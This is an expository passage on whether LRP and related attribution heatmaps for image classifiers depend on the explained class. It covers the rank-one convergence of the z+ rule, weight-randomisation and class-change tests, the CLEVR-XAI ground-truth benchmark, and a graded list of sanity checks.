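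Adebayo and colleagues also showed how edges can appear in a map without any training. They analysed a network with one kernel, a ReLU and sum-pooling, a two-dimensional version of the three-pixel network. A pixel's derivative is the sum of the weights that connect it to active neurons. With the kernel (2, −1) and the pixels (1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3), the third neuron computes 2·1 − 3 = −1 and is off, while the others are on. The derivatives of the four inner pixels are 1, −1, 2 and 1, so the two pixels beside the edge stand out. Another kernel would give other values, but the derivative can still change only near an edge, because in a uniform area the same neurons are active around every pixel.

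### Testing the propagation rules

Adebayo and colleagues did not test the z⁺ rule, but Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) did in *When Explanations Lie*, along with other settings of the αβ rule, LRP-0, PatternAttribution, guided backpropagation and several related methods. They also tested DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference image. They used 200 validation images and three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two dense layers.

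The first test, a class-change test, compares the heatmap for the correct class with one for a randomly chosen class. The structural similarity index (SSIM) measures how similar the two heatmaps are by comparing their local patterns, and equals 1 if they are identical. One group of methods, including z⁺, scored very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example on VGG-16, the z⁺ heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same.

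Randomising the weights of VGG-16 from the last layer to the first separated the methods into the same two groups. The first group's heatmaps stayed similar after the randomisation reached the convolutional layers. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole z⁺ heatmap, so the researchers compared the original heatmap with both the new one and its negative, and kept the higher similarity. They also found a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues that had kept guided backpropagation's heatmaps identical while the early layers changed. After the bug was fixed, guided backpropagation still failed the check when only the last layer was random.

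These tests show that a heatmap doesn't depend on the upper layers, but they don't show where the information is lost. To find out, Sixt and colleagues left the weights unchanged and replaced the relevances at an upper layer with random numbers. They did this twice for the same image, propagated both sets downward, and measured the cosine between the results at each layer. A cosine of 1 means that the two sets, which began as unrelated noise, have become multiples of each other.

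For every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, the cosine reached at least 0.99, although the αβ rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. That setting also produced noisier heatmaps. PatternAttribution converged more slowly than z⁺ but still exponentially, so learning the search direction from data doesn't solve the problem. Depth isn't the main cause, since z⁺ reached a median cosine above 0.999999 in the small six-layer network.

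### Why the upper layers stop mattering

Each step of the backward pass multiplies the relevances by a matrix whose column k contains the fractions of neuron k's relevance that go to the neurons below. Passing relevance through several layers multiplies it by the product of their matrices. Under z⁺, these matrices have no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector. Multiplying any upper-layer relevances by this rank-one matrix gives a multiple of that vector, so the upper layers can change only the scale and sign of the heatmap.

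Suppose that each layer has two neurons and that every step uses the matrix A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

| Product | First column | Second column | Cosine between columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| A² | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| A³ | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

Dividing A by 3 makes its columns sum to 1, as z⁺ requires, and leaves the angles unchanged. After three layers, the inputs receive (0.519, 0.481) if one unit of relevance enters at the first upper neuron, and (0.481, 0.519) if it enters at the second. After ten layers, the two results differ by less than 0.00002 at each input. Because the rule conserves relevance, the heatmaps for different classes then show nearly the same pattern, each multiplied by its class's score.

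The proof follows the largest angle between any two columns. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces the columns with non-negative combinations of the old ones, which lie within the cone that the old columns span. The largest angle therefore never grows, so its cosine never falls, and since a cosine can't exceed 1, it must approach a limit. That limit must be 1, because otherwise further multiplications would keep raising the cosine by at least a fixed factor until it passed 1.

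This argument can fail if the matrices approach one that has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. The z⁺ rule in the three-pixel network is an example of the second case, because it sends all the relevance of h₁ to the first pixel and all the relevance of h₂ to the second. The columns are therefore (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the two relevances don't mix. Under the w² rule, the columns are (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.2), with a cosine of 0.24. Convolutions with 1 × 1 kernels never mix different positions, so their relevances converge only within each position. Larger kernels overlap, so their relevances also converge across positions, but more slowly than in dense layers.

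The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, so the measurements on real networks matter more for practice. Sixt and colleagues also simulated products of random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers, treating every kernel as 1 × 1. When the matrices were non-negative, the columns of the product converged exponentially and were indistinguishable at the computer's precision after seven multiplications.

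After convergence, the heatmap still depends on the lower layers' weights and the activations from the forward pass, because both appear in the z⁺ fractions. It loses information from the higher layers, such as which class the user wants to explain.

Sixt and colleagues conclude that negative relevances are crucial for avoiding convergence, and an experiment with DeepLIFT supports this. DeepLIFT keeps positive and negative relevances separate but lets each influence the other. When the researchers removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods.

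Some negative entries aren't enough to prevent convergence. If the off-diagonal entries of A are −1 instead of 1, its columns still sum to 1 after normalization, but the columns of its cube are (14, −13) and (−13, 14). Their cosine is −0.997, so again only scale and sign are left. Real layers have different matrices, so this example doesn't predict how a signed rule will behave in a trained network. But the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1, in Sixt and colleagues' notation, subtracts negative contributions and still converged.

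### What composite rules restore

Montavon, Samek and Müller had already advised against using many dense layers, because relevance could lose its connection to the class on its way to the input. A composite that uses LRP-0 in the dense layers avoids the convergence there. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that such composites distinguished better between classes, and Sixt and colleagues confirmed that the composites' heatmaps for VGG-16 changed when the weights were random.

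However, the convergence began again as soon as the backward pass reached the convolutional layers, where the composite used the αβ rule. The heatmaps seemed to keep the same local structure, with some areas brighter and others darker. Sixt and Landgraf explain that z⁺ creates a fixed pattern in the convolutional layers, and the relevances from the dense layers can only rescale it. If the last convolutional output has 8 × 8 positions, the rescaling also has a resolution of 8 × 8.

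On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of that grid is 28 pixels wide, which is fine enough to move relevance from a cat on the left to a dog on the right. Within a cell, the heatmap may highlight an ear's outline in sharp detail, but that detail would be nearly the same for every class, so it would not be evidence for one breed over another.

Whether the remedy works also depends on the architecture. The composite did not prevent global convergence in ResNet-50. This network averages each feature map over all positions before its single dense layer, so LRP-0 gives every position the same gradient. Its last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, where a few 3 × 3 kernels can mix relevance across the whole image. These results do not show how a composite with LRP-ε and LRP-γ in the convolutional layers would behave, since those rules keep some negative contributions.

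Another remedy is to subtract a heatmap for the other classes from the heatmap for the chosen class. In the matrix example, subtracting the two results after three layers leaves (0.037, −0.037). Subtraction makes the remaining difference visible, but it can't recover detail that the layers have removed. The contrastive version of excitation backpropagation introduces negative entries only in the final dense layer. Sixt and colleagues note that adding more dense layers below that layer would make the heatmaps insensitive to the class again.

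### Objections to randomisation and class-change tests

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, accept weight randomisation as an auxiliary check, but object that it doesn't measure the quality of an explanation for a real prediction, because the randomised network isn't the one that people use. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that a method explains predictions well, and even a method that generated random noise, using the weights as the seed, would pass easily.

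They also argue that similar heatmaps for different classes are unsurprising, because an image classifier detects the same features for every class and only the final linear layer combines them into class scores. That is true of the forward pass, but the final layer weights the features differently for each class. In the earlier example with three hidden neurons, LRP-0 gave the second and third neurons opposite signs for cat and dog. If the second neuron detects pointed ears and the third a long snout, the two heatmaps should differ at the ears and the snout.

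*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of a randomisation test depends on the data and the task. If every image contains one bright object on a plain background, heatmaps for a trained and a random network may both highlight the object because there is little else to highlight. The modified test uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. One network learned to predict a shape and another a digit. Their heatmaps highlighted the correct object and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed this test.

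This result is compatible with the failures Sixt and colleagues found, because training a network for another task changes all its layers, including the lower ones that guided backpropagation and z⁺ still depend on. A method can therefore pass the modified test even if it ignores the last layer. The modified test suits someone who wants to know which of two objects a network has learned to use, but someone comparing two classes in the same network needs the class-change test.

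In a more recent defence, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that the heatmaps often change little when the model's weights are randomised, but argues that this is because they show the input information used in a decision rather than a score for each input. The paper points out that such methods have helped people find spurious correlations. This could justify using the heatmaps to look for suspicious image regions. But this interpretation abandons the idea of relevance as a share of the class score, which was the reason for requiring conservation. Conservation alone doesn't make a heatmap depend on the class either. The rules that Gibaru and Nyiri compared on VGG-16 all conserved the score but differed in how much their heatmaps depended on the class.

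### Images with known relevant objects

Sixt and Landgraf describe evaluating explanations as circular. People want an explanation because they don't understand the network, so they have no independent way to tell whether the explanation is right. Arras and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using a task in which the relevant objects are known in advance.

The CLEVR-XAI benchmark has 10,000 computer-generated images, each with three to ten objects of different shapes, sizes, colours and materials on a plain grey surface. A network receives an image and a question and chooses one of 28 answers. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object, such as what material a small cyan sphere is made of. The program that generates the images places each object, so it can also produce a mask of the pixels that belong to the sphere.

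Another 100,000 questions involve counting, comparisons or spatial relations. Several objects may matter for these, and there is no single way to decide which, so Arras and colleagues created several masks for each question. The strictest contains only the objects that the question singles out. A looser one contains every object that any step of the reasoning selects. Another contains all the objects in the image and provides a weak check that relevance stays off the background.

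Mass accuracy and rank accuracy measure how well a heatmap agrees with a mask. Mass accuracy is the fraction of the total relevance that falls inside the mask. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the K most relevant pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. For the heatmap (3, 1, 0) and a mask of the first and third pixels, mass accuracy is 3/4. Rank accuracy is 1/2, because the two most relevant pixels are the first and second, and only the first is in the mask. Neither measure requires relevance to cover the whole object, since a network may need only part of it.

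The design has clear advantages over tests on photographs. It leaves the network and images unaltered, the background carries no information, and different questions about the same image have different correct masks. But the scores are best-case figures, because Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the heatmaps' three colour channels and reported the best one for each method and measure. They also used the benchmark to select each method's settings. Someone with an ordinary photograph has no mask to guide these choices.

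The 2022 journal version reports that z⁺ heatmaps matched the target objects closely, and suggests that the convergence found by Sixt and colleagues might dominate only in networks with very many layers. The near-perfect convergence in the six-layer CIFAR-10 network counts against this suggestion.

Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with a class-change test. They trained the same type of network, which answered 93.47% of the questions correctly (the original answered 93.3%). They compared 1,000 z⁺ heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and with heatmaps for a different question. The heatmaps for the wrong answer looked the same, but those for a different question highlighted other regions.

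The architecture explains the difference. The convolutional part outputs an 8 × 8 grid, and the network forms all 4,096 pairs of grid positions and attaches an encoding of the question to each. The question therefore changes the activations in the layers that follow, and z⁺ uses those activations to divide relevance. The choice of answer affects only the start of the backward pass, and its influence disappears as relevance moves back toward the input.

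Both sets of researchers could therefore be right about what they measured. The heatmaps usefully highlight the object the question is about, but they do not show why the network chose "sphere" over "cube". Some similarity between the maps is reasonable, because evidence for either shape should lie on the same object. Yet Sixt and Landgraf point out that if someone altered the final layers so that the network predicted spheres as cubes, the heatmap would not reveal the change.

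### Checks in order of effort

Sarpong and Commey trace failed sanity checks and similar problems to the assumptions behind each attribution method, and recommend that studies report those assumptions. The following checks start with the one that takes the least effort. If a heatmap fails a check, that casts doubt on a particular assumption.

1. Add up the relevance in every layer, including the share left to biases. In a failure, the total drifts away from the score, or the pixels receive only a small part of it. This puts in doubt the assumption that every neuron passes on what it receives, or that the code implements the rule correctly.

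2. Explain a second class for the same image, preferably one that contains objects of both classes. In a failure, the two heatmaps are the same up to scale. The assumption in doubt is that the heatmap explains the score of a particular class. Compare signed relevances as well as absolute ones, because a class difference may appear only in the signs.

3. Start the backward pass from random relevances and measure the cosine between the results at each layer. In a failure, it approaches 1, and the layers where it rises show which rules are responsible. This puts in doubt the assumption that those rules preserve information from above. In convolutional layers, measure the cosine at each position and also compare the whole heatmaps, since the amounts at different positions may still vary.

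4. Randomise the weights from the output layer downward. In a failure, the heatmap keeps its pattern after the prediction has become meaningless. The assumption in doubt is that the pattern comes from what the network learned and not from the image or the architecture. An image with several objects makes the result easier to interpret.

5. If the heatmap relies on the training-free relevance model, recompute the top-down terms at the root points. In a failure, they differ greatly from their values at the image, or the roots lie in other linear regions, as they did in Sixt and Landgraf's small network. This puts in doubt the constant-factor assumption and the use of Taylor's theorem to justify the rule.

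6. Remove pixels in order of relevance. In a failure, the score falls no faster than it does for a random order. The assumption in doubt is that highly relevant pixels have a large effect on the score, although the altered images may also be too unfamiliar to the network for a fair test.

7. Test the method on a task with known relevant objects. In a failure, much of the relevance lies outside the mask. This puts in doubt the assumption that the heatmap locates the evidence, but the network may also have learned to use something other than the intended object. Changing only that object and checking whether the answer changes can help to separate the two explanations.
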